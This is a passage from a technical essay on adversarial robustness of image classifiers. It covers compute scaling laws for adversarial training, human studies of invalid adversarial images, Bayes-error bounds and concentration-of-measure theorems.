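The training takes about 7,822 · N · D arithmetic operations, compared with the usual estimate of 6 · N · D for ordinary training of language models. The number is larger partly because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image, so one forward pass takes about 290 operations per weight. Adversarial training also needs the equivalent of 27 forward passes per image: 20 for ten attack steps, one to get the clean output that the attack compares against, two to compute the loss and four to update the weights. Ordinary training needs three, so each adversarial update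 takes nine times as much computation. The simple rule for PGD training would give eleven times, but a backward pass takes less computation when it computes a gradient only for the image.

The record network is a good test of the fit because it used about six times as much computation as the largest run in the fit. It has 366 million weights and trained on 500 million images, drawn mostly from a pool of 300 million generated ones. With F = 1.65, the three terms are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561, which sum to 0.695. The line converts this to an accuracy of 73.7%. The network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.71%, which, after adjusting for the difference between the attacks, is about a point better than predicted. One in eight of its training images was a real photograph, which may have helped.

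### What the next points cost

The record run took about 7,822 × 366 million × 500 million ≈ 1.4 × 10²¹ operations. If the images get no better and developers always choose the best balance between network size and number of images, the formula gives these prices for further gains:

| Gain in robust accuracy | Computation, as a multiple of the record run |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 2.5 |
| 2 points | 7 |
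| 3 points | 21 |
| 5 points | 365 |
| 8 points | about 900,000 |

No amount of computation would raise accuracy by ten points, because the floor of 0.561 corresponds to an accuracy of about 84%. The start of the table is consistent with actual results. Bartoldson and colleagues' smaller network scored 71.59%, and the record run scored 2.1 points higher with about seven times as much computation.

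Reaching human level, which Bartoldson and colleagues put at about 90%, requires better images as well as more computation. They estimate that it would take 10³⁰ operations, 700 million times as many as the record run, assuming an unlimited supply of images with an FID of 0. That computation would take 25,000 chips about 3,000 years. The best use of it would be to train a network with about 3 trillion weights on about 45 trillion images, and the formula predicts an accuracy of nearly 89% for that network.

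The exact power of ten is uncertain because the curve is so flat here that going from 88% to 89% multiplies the computation by about 1,200. A small error in the floor, or in the estimate of human accuracy, would change the answer enormously. The weaker conclusion still holds that nobody will reach 90% by running the 2024 method on more chips.

### How far to trust the plateau

With perfect images, the floor is 0.48 and the predicted accuracy levels off at 89.8%, the study's often-quoted plateau "near 90%". This prediction depends on several steps, some much weaker than others.

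The runs in the fit used between about 2 × 10¹⁷ and 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, a range of three powers of ten. The human-level estimate is almost ten powers of ten above that range. It also requires images with an FID of 0, but the best images had an FID of 1.65. The record run showed that the formula works a short distance outside the data, which is useful for planning the next run but is weak evidence about the limit.

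The height of the floor also depends on the choice of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues tried a more complicated one that fits low-quality images better. It raises the floor from 0.48 to 0.52, which lowers the plateau from 90% to 87%. They also fitted a plain power law, with no floor, to the lowest loss reached at each level of computation. At 10²⁵ operations, with images as good as an existing generator's, the power law predicts a loss of 0.50, or 88% accuracy, and the main formula predicts 0.61, or 80%. The three fits agree reasonably well on existing runs, but we can't tell from those runs which fit is right for much larger ones.

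The conversion from loss to accuracy seems to be the weakest step. The line fits the observed runs very well (R² = 0.98), but those runs reached only about 71% accuracy. At zero loss the line would give an accuracy of 126%, so the relationship can't stay linear. A floor on the loss also doesn't imply a ceiling on accuracy. A network that gave the right class a probability of 62% on every image, attacked or not, would have a TRADES loss of 0.48, which is the predicted floor, and still classify every image correctly. Real networks probably won't behave like this, and the group's own small study of human viewers supports a limit in the same region. Still, the scaling runs alone don't show that 90% is the highest accuracy a classifier can reach.

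Every network in the fit was also a WideResNet trained with ten-step TRADES, and an earlier scaling law shows why that matters. Debenedetti and colleagues took the best accuracy at each level of computation among their 320 networks and fitted

accuracy = 50.86 · (computation)^0.01

With that exponent, ten times the computation raises an accuracy of 60% to only 61.4%. Their version of a strong 2021 recipe, with a WideResNet-70-16 and a million generated images, reached 59.92%. The 2024 record run used roughly 34 times as much computation as that network, for which the formula predicts about 62%, but it scored almost 12 points higher.

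The formula was a fair summary of the recipes in the experiment, but those recipes used at most a million images from an older generator, and Zekai Wang's group had already done much better with more and better images. Debenedetti and colleagues noticed that accuracy rose faster with computation when generated images were included, and they recommended work on extra data. They also could not reproduce the 2021 recipe's published score of 63.58%. They checked their code and settings but never found the cause of the 3.7-point gap, which is larger than the gain their formula gives for ten times the computation.

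### Changing the network or the training signal

The network of Wu and colleagues is the clearest case so far of a result above the WideResNet curve. It is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into small patches and can combine information from any of them at every layer. Transformers had done poorly on this test, and their best score on the leaderboard in 2022 was 57.58%. Wu and colleagues thought the reason was a lack of data. They used the 50 million images that Zekai Wang's group had released, and replaced the usual training algorithm, which hardly worked for transformers, with a newer one, Lion.

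Their transformer saw 500 million training images, as many as the record WideResNet, but it had fewer weights (302 million), and the generated images it trained on were slightly worse and much more repetitive. Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts about 73.1% for a WideResNet of that size trained on images of that quality, even under the weaker attack. The transformer got 74.97% under AutoAttack. Lion doesn't explain the difference, because it improved a WideResNet by only 0.1 points.

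Longer training accounts for a good part of the final score. After 100 million training images, the same transformer scored 72.17%. A network with less than a third as many weights reached 72.52% after 300 million. The new design gives a better starting point, but further gains still take a lot of computation, which Wu and colleagues name as a problem. Nobody has yet published the obvious next experiment, which is to train a transformer of this kind on the 300 million better images.

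Huang and colleagues changed the training signal instead. To clean up a noisy picture, a diffusion model has to recognise what is in it, so its internal values contain information about the object that survives small disturbances. Developers normally ignore these values and use only the images the model produces. Huang and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards the classifier for representing an attacked image much as the diffusion model represents the original with a little noise added. A small extra network translates between the two representations during training, but the finished classifier doesn't include it and so runs no slower.

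On CIFAR-10, the results under AutoAttack were:

| Network | Generated images | Without the extra term | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | None | 55.27% | 57.71% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 63.35% | 64.09% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 67.31% | 67.86% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/2) | 50 million | 71.31% | 72.03% |

These gains are small, but the extra term added only about 4% to the training time. With a million generated images, it did slightly better than doubling the length of training, which raised accuracy from 63.35% to 63.96%. The gain from the term was largest without generated images, which suggests that the two uses of the diffusion model partly overlap.

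The benefit seems to depend on learning to remove noise. When Huang and colleagues used representations from an ordinary classifier trained on noisy images, accuracy was 62.62%, compared with 63.35% without any extra term. On ImageNet, representations from three well-known image models that had not learned by denoising made training collapse, even when the weight on the extra term was greatly reduced.

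### ImageNet and web-scale training

Far more real data is available for ImageNet than for CIFAR-10, since the internet contains billions of photographs. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and its usual ℓ∞ budget is 4/255, half that of CIFAR-10, so scores on the two tests aren't comparable. Until late 2023, the best robust accuracy on ImageNet was 59.6%, from networks with about 200 million weights. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) raised it to 71.0% in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. Their method, AdvXL, used a transformer with about a billion weights and a collection of more than a billion web images.

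Web images have captions instead of class labels. Wang, Li and colleagues used an existing text network, with its weights fixed, to turn each caption into a list of numbers. They trained the image network to produce a matching list for the picture, even after an attack had altered the picture to push the two lists apart. To classify a photograph, they compared its list with the lists for the class names.

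They saved computation by training in two stages. The long first stage used small images and attacks of only one or two steps, and the short second stage used full-size images and three-step PGD. For a smaller network trained on ImageNet alone, the second stage raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 39.3% to 52.5%, close to the 54.5% reached by training on full-size images throughout. Without the two stages, the largest run would have needed about 20 times as much computation.

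The run took about 12 times the computation of the previous best network and gained 11.4 points. On CIFAR-10, the formula of Bartoldson and colleagues gives a gain of about two and a half points for the same increase in computation. Judging by the smaller runs, I would guess that the difference comes less from efficiency than from real photographs of new scenes, which add something that more computation on the same images does not.

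The smaller runs support this. Training a transformer on 13 million photographs instead of 1.3 million, for the same number of steps, raised its accuracy under PGD from 54.7% to 56.1%. A network twice as large gained almost nothing on the smaller collection (54.7% to 54.9%) but more than two points on the larger one, after longer training. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, which tested 36 vision models against weaker black-box changes, found that some models trained on carefully selected images beat others trained on much larger collections.

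Wang and colleagues saw no sign of saturation, even at five billion training samples. Progress since then has been slower. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) reached 71.54% on ImageNet with generated images and larger networks, half a point more than AdvXL. They also encountered a new problem, as the training loss oscillated and the network then overfitted to the attacks. The small gain could mean that ImageNet scores are flattening too, or only that generated images are less useful than a billion new photographs. The diffusion-model term of Huang and colleagues also raised a mid-sized convolutional network's ImageNet score from 54.34% to 56.42%, with about 13% more training time.

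## Whether the images themselves set a limit below 100%

The scaling formula for CIFAR-10 levels off near 90% even with perfect training images, and Bartoldson and colleagues investigated whether the formula or the test was at fault. The test relies on the assumption that no change of up to 8/255 alters what a picture shows. If some changes do, the test marks a network wrong for giving the answer most people would give. The group called such pictures invalid adversarial images and looked for them among the images that had fooled its own best network.

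### The human study

AutoAttack fooled that network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team classified the attacked versions in a web application over several days, marking each answer as low or high confidence. They then did the same for the unattacked versions. GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, also classified the attacked versions.

The published averages imply that a viewer got about 1,675 of the attacked images right, or 64%, which was 25% below the viewers' accuracy on the clean versions. GPT-4 got 44% right. To estimate a human score for the whole test, the group assumed that people would correctly classify all 7,371 images on which the network had withstood the attack:

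(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 ≈ 90.46%

Viewers who weren't sure were still often right, partly by luck. The group therefore counted an image as valid if at least two of the four viewers gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. This left 1,902 valid images and 727 invalid ones. In 39% of the invalid images, most viewers chose the same wrong class as the network, so the attack had in effect turned the image into a different animal or vehicle, while the rest didn't clearly show anything.

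Removing the invalid images leaves 10,000 − 727 = 9,273. The network had failed on every image removed, so its number of correct answers stays the same and its score rises from 73.71% to

7,371 / 9,273 = 79.49%

The estimate for people rises too, from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the gap between people and the network stays at about 17 points. Invalid images help explain why people fall short of 100% on this test, but not why the network falls short of people. Of the 26 points the network loses, about seven come from invalid images and 19 from images that someone could still recognise.

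### How far to trust the 90%

Three viewers are very few, and all of them worked with the people whose network was being tested. The count of 727 also depends on the number of viewers, because with ten, at least one person would have been confident and right about more of the images, and fewer would have counted as invalid. GPT-4's vote depended on its prompt, as warning it about attacks improved its accuracy by about 5% on a subset of the images.

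Some of the pictures were hard to classify even without the attack. The viewers' scores imply that they misclassified between 11% and 15% of the clean versions, so the attack can't have caused all their mistakes on the attacked ones.

The 90.46% figure is probably too high as an estimate of human robust accuracy, for two reasons. First, nobody looked at the other 7,371 attacked images, and people probably wouldn't classify all of them correctly. Second, the attack was aimed at the network. An attacker who could run the same search against a person would presumably find more damaging changes, and Bartoldson and colleagues note that their figures don't show how people would do in that case.

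The revised score of 79.49% is probably too high as well. AutoAttack returns one successful change per image. If that change makes a horse look like a dog, another permitted change may still fool the network while leaving the horse recognisable, and removing the image leaves that failure uncounted. The leading network failed on all 727 removed images, so testing a rival on the remaining 9,273 would put the rival at a disadvantage. Given these uncertainties, the close match between the human estimate and the scaling formula's plateau is only weak evidence for either.

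### Attacks on robust networks change what people see

The evidence that invalid images exist is stronger than the evidence for how many there are. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, Gaziv and colleagues found in 2023 that small ℓ2 changes to ImageNet photographs can fool people, and do so more easily when they come from attacking a robustly trained network. Extra time to look doesn't always help. Earlier work by Elsayed and colleagues attacked undefended networks, and the resulting images fooled people only when shown briefly.

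*Improved Network Robustness with Adversary Critic* (2018) reports a similar contrast from paid annotators, who labelled attacked versions of 10,000 test images. People still gave the original label after attacks on an undefended network, but high-confidence attacks on the paper's defended network changed the label they gave. Each image had only one annotator. In another example, from Fort's own defence, people consistently took a picture of the sea for a mountain after an attack within 8/255.

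The likely reason is that an undefended network relies partly on patterns that people don't notice, so an attacker can change its answer without altering the features a person would use. A robust network ignores more of those patterns, so the attacker has to alter visible features, such as the outline of a head or the texture of fur. If this is right, invalid images will account for a growing share of the remaining errors as networks improve.

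A visible change to an image doesn't necessarily make its label wrong. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey that asked people whether an image had been altered and used 8/255 as its example of a highly perturbed image. Someone can easily see that a photograph of a truck has been altered and still recognise the truck.

The same problem can affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that looks like either a dog or a horse after the ten-step attack used in training, but the network is still trained to label it "horse". They don't estimate how many training images are like this.

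### CIFAR-10 photographs are far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that nothing in the images prevents a perfect score. (This is not the Yang behind the smoothing theorems.) The standard test lets an attacker change each colour value by up to 8/255, so an attacker can make two photographs identical only if no colour value differs by more than 16/255. They found that the closest pair of CIFAR-10 training photographs from different classes has an ℓ∞ distance (the largest difference in any colour value) of 0.212, or about 54/255. The smallest distance between a test photograph and a training photograph of another class is 0.220, or about 56/255.

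The distances also exceeded twice the usual budget on three other datasets, after a handful of bad examples were removed from two of them. The bad examples in SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, included one image that appeared twice with different labels. No classifier can label both copies correctly, even without an attack.

Separation of this kind guarantees that a perfect classifier for the sample exists. Suppose a classifier stores all the training photographs and assigns each input the class of the nearest one. An attacker who starts from a stored photograph of a horse can move at most 8/255 away from it. The altered image is still at least (54 − 8)/255 = 46/255 from every photograph of another class, so the classifier labels it "horse". The same argument works for any budget below 27/255. It would also cover the test photographs if they are equally far apart and the classifier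 stores them with their labels, though storing those labels would invalidate the test.

Yang and colleagues' result doesn't conflict with the human study, because they measured distances between photographs, whereas the invalid images lie in the gaps between photographs, where the dataset has no labels. The test gives each of these images the label of the photograph it came from. A classifier that stores the test photographs would therefore call an image "horse" because it started as a horse, even if everyone who looked at it saw a dog. That classifier would score 100%, higher than a person would. So the 727 invalid images limit the score of a classifier that labels images as people do, but not of every classifier.

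The ℓ∞ distance is also an odd measure of how different two photographs are. Two pictures are 54/255 apart if the red value of one pixel differs by that amount and everything else matches. The large distances show that CIFAR-10 has no near-duplicates across classes, but they are weak evidence of how easily someone could confuse a small picture of a cat with one of a dog.

A trained network doesn't have the test photographs, so it has to work out the class from the attacked picture alone. Yang and colleagues blame current training methods for the poor results. The robust networks they examined did much better on training images than on test images, and the gap narrowed with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) similarly concludes that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise,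 and that the amount of training data matters a great deal.

Yang and colleagues note that their theorem would apply to all photographs of the ten classes only if the classes stayed separated however many photographs one collected. They suggest that close pairs from different classes may exist but be too rare to appear in the dataset.

### The best error any classifier could have

If the classes overlap, even an ideal classifier must make mistakes. Suppose a blurry picture could show a cat or a dog, and 70% of the photographs that look exactly like it show cats. The best answer is "cat", which is wrong 30% of the time. The Bayes error is the average of this unavoidable error over all pictures, and a classifier that always gives the most probable answer is Bayes-optimal.

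An attacker can also create overlap by making two photographs from different classes identical. Some theorems derive unavoidable errors from high-dimensional geometry, but one can also look for such pairs in an actual dataset. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, did this for two classes:

1. Take k photographs from each class.
2. Link a photograph of one class to a photograph of the other if their distance is at most twice the budget.
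3. Choose as many linked pairs as possible, using each photograph at most once. Call the number of pairs m.
4. The lowest possible error is m / 2k.

No classifier can be right about both members of a linked pair, so it makes at least one error per pair. With five cats, five dogs and two such pairs, every classifier makes at least two errors in ten, or 20%. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that some classifier reaches this limit exactly if it can be any function, not just one that a neural network can learn.

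For 2,000 training photographs each of cats and horses from CIFAR-10, the method gave a lowest possible error of zero up to an ℓ∞ budget of about 0.2, or 51/255. The error reached 50% at a budget of 0.5, because an attacker can then turn every photograph into the same plain grey.

With more than two classes, the lowest possible error depends on more than which pairs of photographs an attacker can make identical. Suppose an attacker can make any two of a cat, a dog and a deer photograph identical, but no single picture is within reach of all three. A classifier that always gives the same answer for the same picture can be right about only one of the three photographs. A classifier that guesses at random between the two possible classes for each shared picture is right about each photograph half the time. If random answers are allowed, the lowest possible error is 1/2. If one picture is within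 reach of all three photographs, the lowest possible error is 2/3.

In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss* (2023), Dai, Ding and colleagues turned these conflicts into a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. With ten classes, they would have had to check groups of up to ten photographs, which was too slow. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 4, using only pairs took about three minutes, adding groups of three took nearly three hours, and adding groups of four didn't finish within a day. At small budgets, the larger groups made no noticeable difference to the result.

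The lowest possible error on the CIFAR-10 training images was zero at ℓ2 budgets of 1 and 2. The larger budget covers every change the standard test permits, since none has an ℓ2 length above 1.74. This confirms, by a different method, that a perfect score is possible on the training images. Trained networks did far worse. On a smaller problem with only planes, birds and ships, TRADES could not get the error much below 60%, compared with 67% for guessing, at a budget where the lowest possible error was close to zero.

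### A limit of 67%?

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, reached a very different result. They used kernel density estimation to try to describe each class as a whole, including photographs that nobody has taken. This method places a small smooth bump around every known photograph and adds up the bumps to estimate how likely any other picture is.

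A robust classifier has to extend every photograph's label to its neighbours, so the calculation blurs each class over the perturbation budget. Blurring provably never lowers the Bayes error. In a two-dimensional example with two crescent-shaped classes, it raised the error from 8.54% to 9.24%. The final step also counts every input too close to the boundary between the blurred classes as an error. This limits certified accuracy on the crescents to 85.72%, and a trained network reached 84.24%.

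For CIFAR-10 they calculated a limit of 67.49%, at a budget of only 2/255. The three studies compare as follows:

| Study | What it treats as the data | Budget | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagoji and colleagues | 2,000 training images from each of two classes | ℓ∞, up to about 51/255 | 0% |
| Dai and colleagues | The training images of all ten classes | ℓ2, 1 and 2 | 0% |
| Zhang and Sun | Estimated densities of all ten classes | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 32.51% |

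The zeros are probably too optimistic for photographs in general. Collecting more photographs can create new conflicts but can't remove old ones, and 50,000 photographs are spread very thinly over 3,072 dimensions. This sparsity also makes a density very hard to estimate. Wider bumps in the density estimate make the classes overlap more, so the answer depends heavily on the bump width, which can't be determined from the data.

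There are good reasons to doubt the 67.49% limit. The leading network keeps 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget four times as large, and it must do at least as well at 2/255. That score is only an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy, so it doesn't strictly contradict the limit, but AutoAttack would have to be missing adversarial examples for at least six images in every hundred, which would be surprising for an adversarially trained network. The calculation also places the boundary where the blurred classes cross, but a classifier could put its boundary where fewer images lie, or have no boundary at all, like the constant classifier in the stripes example behind TRADES.

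Zhang and Sun answer the separation argument by pointing to CIFAR-10H, which collects labels from many people for each CIFAR-10 image. People disagreed about more than a third of the images, so even photographs that are far apart can have uncertain labels. This is a fair objection to treating each label as certain. However, a single dissenting vote counts as disagreement, and the best networks classify nearly all clean test images correctly, so uncertain labels alone can't lower accuracy by anything like 32 points.

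### What a better test would do

The fixed budget is a compromise. Goodfellow (2018) explains in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that, ideally, people would label every attacked image, but this is slow and expensive, so researchers keep the original label and choose a budget small enough that the label stays correct. By his criterion, the budget should be as large as possible without changing any image's true class. The human study suggests that 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 photographs.

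One remedy is to count an attack only if people still give the changed picture its original label. If they didn't, the attacker would have to look for another change, because the network might also have a valid adversarial example for the same photograph. The drawback is that people would have to judge a new set of attacked images for each new network.

Judging only a sample would take much less work. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) had six people identify objects in photographs that an attack had overlaid with geometric patterns. With 25 photographs at each level of difficulty and ten possible answers, their average accuracy stayed above 93%, so the attack had mostly left the objects recognisable. A similar check on a few hundred of a network's failures would give a rough estimate of how many are invalid.

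Current robust networks aren't good enough substitutes for people in judging what an image shows. Reznik and Sipper (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between two classes for each. On images generated to make other networks disagree, all four classifiers predicted people's choices better than chance, but less accurately than the majority choice of the other participants did. The same was true of 17 more networks from RobustBench.

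The other remedy is to fit the budget to each image. If a horse starts to look like a dog at 6/255, its budget might be 5/255, while a large, clear truck might get 12/255. People would need to set these budgets only once, every network would face the same test, and no photograph would have to be removed. But finding the right budget means searching for changes that alter what people see, and a failed search doesn't prove that no such change exists, just as a failed attack doesn't prove that a network is robust.

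Even a well-chosen size limit can't separate harmless changes from meaningful ones, since two changes of equal size can have very different effects. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) tested this on images of handwritten digits by changing a limited number of pixels to try to change which digit each image showed. For 55 of 100 images, at least 70% of the human evaluators agreed on a new label. A network that kept its original answer on those images would pass the usual robustness test but be wrong about the digit.

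## Theorems that say adversarial examples cannot be avoided

In 2018, several groups proved that, under certain assumptions, every classifier, or at least every classifier that makes any mistakes, must have adversarial examples close to almost every input. The main proofs all rely on a property of high-dimensional space and don't use any details of neural networks, so whether they apply to photographs depends on how photographs are distributed in that space.

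### Concentration of measure

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If a point has the same number of values, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its length is typically √3,072, or about 55, and almost always between 53 and 58.

Suppose a classifier is wrong whenever the first value is above 2.33, which happens for 1% of points. Half of all points have a first value above 0, so an attacker can push any of these into the error region by adding at most 2.33 to that value, about 4% of a typical point's length. A change of 4.65, only about 8% of the length, is enough for 99% of points.

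This classifier has its errors in the best possible place. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains in some detail, is a relative of the fact that a circle has the shortest boundary of all shapes with the same area. It states that, among regions with the same probability, those with a single flat edge have the fewest points within any given distance. So for any classifier on this data,

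share of points within distance η of an error ≥ Φ(η − Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate))

where Φ(t) is the share of the bell curve to the left of t. If the errors are scattered in many small pockets, the attacker has even less far to go.

Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. In high dimensions, almost every point is close to any given region of modest probability, relative to the point's length. The distance of 2.33 is the same in any dimension, but the typical length grows with the number of values. It is about 1.4 for a point with two values, so a change of 2.33 would be more than the typical length. A 224-by-224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, and the same change would be 0.6% of its typical length.

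Reducing the error rate increases the distance to the nearest error only slowly. When the rate falls ten thousandfold, from one error in a hundred to one in a million, the attacker has to go only about twice as far, and half of all points can still lie within 4.75 of an error.

### The concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested this on a task for which they knew the right answer for every possible input. They drew random points from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and trained a network to tell which sphere a point came from. The network had two hidden layers and 1,000 hidden units, and trained on 50 million different points.

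The network then made no errors on 20 million new points. The group attacked it with PGD, pulling each point back onto its own sphere after every step so that it stayed in its original class. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error they could find was 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Almost every point therefore had an error close to it, even though errors were too rare to turn up among 20 million random points.

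Gilmer and colleagues proved that the average distance to an error on the inner sphere is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate)/√n, where n is the dimension. At an error rate of one in ten million, this limit is about 0.23, not far above the measured 0.18. Even at an error rate of 10⁻²⁰, it would be only about 0.41. They trained three quite different networks, the largest with 29 million weights, and whenever they could measure the error rate, the distance was close to the limit. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack stopped finding errors.

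The theorem applies only to classifiers that make errors, and a perfect classifier is possible on this task. A simpler network that squares its inputs learned a perfect solution with unlimited training data. When trained on a million points, the same design made no errors on 20 million test points, but 325 of its 500 coefficients were outside the range that a perfect classifier needs, and it had adversarial examples.

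*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another way to achieve robustness despite the theorem. Two random points on a sphere of radius r are almost always about r√2 apart, so the distances between points show which sphere they are on. A classifier built on these distances is nearly perfect even under attack, after training on a modest amount of data. Its error rate shrinks exponentially with the dimension n, so Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate) grows about as fast as √n, and the theorem's limit no longer shrinks as n increases.

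### From spheres to general theorems

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the result to any distribution that is concentrated under the chosen measure of distance. Suppose that whenever a region holds at least half the probability, 99.9% of all points lie within some distance b of it, and that a classifier is wrong on 1% of points. If fewer than half of all points were within b of an error, the remaining points would hold more than half the probability, so 99.9% of all points would be within b of them. Those 99.9% would have to include some of the errors, but the remaining points are all more than b from any error, which is a contradiction. So at least half of all points are within b of an error, and by the same property 99.9% are within 2b of one.

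For example, if an input consists of n independent values, the attacker needs to change only some multiple of √n of them. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that attackers can find such changes in polynomial time, so in settings like this a defender can't rely on the search being too hard.

Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, looks at each class separately. The assumption is a transportation-cost inequality, which limits how far one would have to move the class's probability to turn it into another distribution, given how much the two distributions differ. Gaussian distributions satisfy it, and so do uniform distributions on spheres. It comes with a number σ, the natural noise level of the class. If a classifier makes some errors on the class, then beyond a distance of

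ε₀ = σ · √(2 · ln(1/error rate))

its robust accuracy on that class is at most exp(−(ε − ε₀)²/2σ²). For an error rate of 1%, ε₀ is about 3σ, and at a budget of 6σ the robust accuracy is at most about 1%. The attacker has to move along the surface on which the data lie.

Dohmatob also gives an ℓ∞ version, in which the attacker needs to change each of the n values by only about ε₀/√n. This can't hold for every classifier, because it fails for the classifier that errs when the first value exceeds 2.33. The formula gives 0.055 for 3,072 values, but changing every value by that much puts less than 1.2% of points within reach of an error, and 1% were errors already.

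Two other theorems don't need the classifier to make any errors. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a smooth generator produces the images from d independent Gaussian values. Smooth here means that a small change to those values makes only a small change to the image. If the generator stretches distances by at most a factor L and no class holds more than half the images, then

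share of images whose label changes within distance η ≥ 1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/2L²)

At η = 2L this is 83%. After rescaling, a typical image has a length of about √d, so a change of length 2L is relatively small if d is large and L is not. The distance can be measured in any norm. The same argument shows that two accurate classifiers must share many adversarial examples, which fits Szegedy and colleagues' observation that these examples transfer between networks.

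Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, drop the generator and assume only that each class has a bounded density on the cube of all possible images, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Let U be the highest density of a class, where 1 is the density of a uniform spread over the whole cube. If the classifier gives that class at most half the cube, then

share of the class misclassified or within ℓ2 distance ε of another label ≥ 1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

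(The published theorem has 2π in the exponent, a slip that Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality*, correct.)

| Theorem | Assumption about the data | Distance | Covers perfect classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Uniform on a sphere | ℓ2 | No |
| Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody | Any concentrated distribution | Any that makes it concentrated | No |
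| Dohmatob | Transportation-cost inequality for each class | Along the data surface | No |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Smooth generator with Gaussian inputs | Any norm | Yes |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Bounded density on the sphere or cube | ℓ2 and others, but very weak for ℓ∞ on the cube | Yes |

The last two theorems count any change of label, including a correct one, so they apply even to a classifier that labels every possible image correctly. For such a classifier, they imply that most images lie close to an image that really belongs to another class. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that small changes would then fool people too. They also argue that if people do withstand small changes, no smooth, high-dimensional generator of this kind can describe natural images.

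### Do photographs meet the assumptions?

The requirement that the classifier makes errors isn't a problem for these theorems. Even the leading CIFAR-10 network gets some clean images wrong.

The assumption that fails is that the images are spread out, and the cube theorem shows by how much. If ten classes each filled a tenth of the cube evenly, fewer than one image in 10,000 would be safe from an ℓ2 change of 1.74, the largest that the standard CIFAR-10 budget permits. But the bound drops below zero, and so guarantees nothing, once U exceeds about 150,000. To keep U below that, a class has to fill at least 1/150,000 of the cube. A box in 3,072 dimensions is that large only if its sides average at least 99.6% of the full brightness range, and almost every picture in such a box would look like random static.

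Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how much space real classes take up, using pictures of vegetable seeds, food and AI-generated scenes. They enclosed each class in the smallest box aligned with the directions in which its images vary. For the seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average class filled about e^(−0.80 × 3,072) of the space, or 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷, and the exponent per dimension rose from 0.80 to 2.91 at 96 by 96 pixels. For classes this small, the cube theorem guarantees adversarial examples only if changes can average about half the brightness range per value, which is enough to turn any picture plain grey. The successful attacks in the study typically needed changes of 0.1% to 1%.

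These volumes are rough estimates, because the group made at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, cropping and otherwise altering a few hundred to a few thousand originals, and new photographs could fall outside the boxes. But the volume of the boxes would have to be larger by a factor with about a thousand digits for the theorem to matter at 32 by 32 pixels.

For the ℓ∞ norm, which the standard test uses, the cube theorem is weak even when the images are spread uniformly over the cube. Suppose a classifier gives one label if an image's first pixel value is above a half and another if it is below. An ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 1.74 can apply all of it to that value and change the label of any image. An ℓ∞ attacker can move the value by only 8/255, which is enough to change the label of about 6% of images. Shafahi and colleagues note that examples like this come close to their bound,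 so a better proof could not strengthen it much.

Shafahi and colleagues also showed that adding pixels doesn't by itself make a task harder to defend. If every pixel of a handwritten digit becomes a block of b × b identical pixels, the change needed to fool every possible classifier grows by a factor of b, and so does the image's length as a vector. CIFAR-10 images and digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have about the same number of values, but classifiers are far easier to fool on CIFAR-10. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater complexity of the photographs. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed" because the limit depends on the dataset, the attacker's strength and the norm.

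The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry that is unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself. According to Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class occupies an exponentially small share of the space, and that this condition is sufficient only if the classes are also well separated.

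### Measured limits on MNIST and CIFAR-10

One can also estimate how robust a classifier with a given error rate could be on an actual dataset, without relying on the theorems' assumptions, by searching for the placement of errors that would make it most robust.

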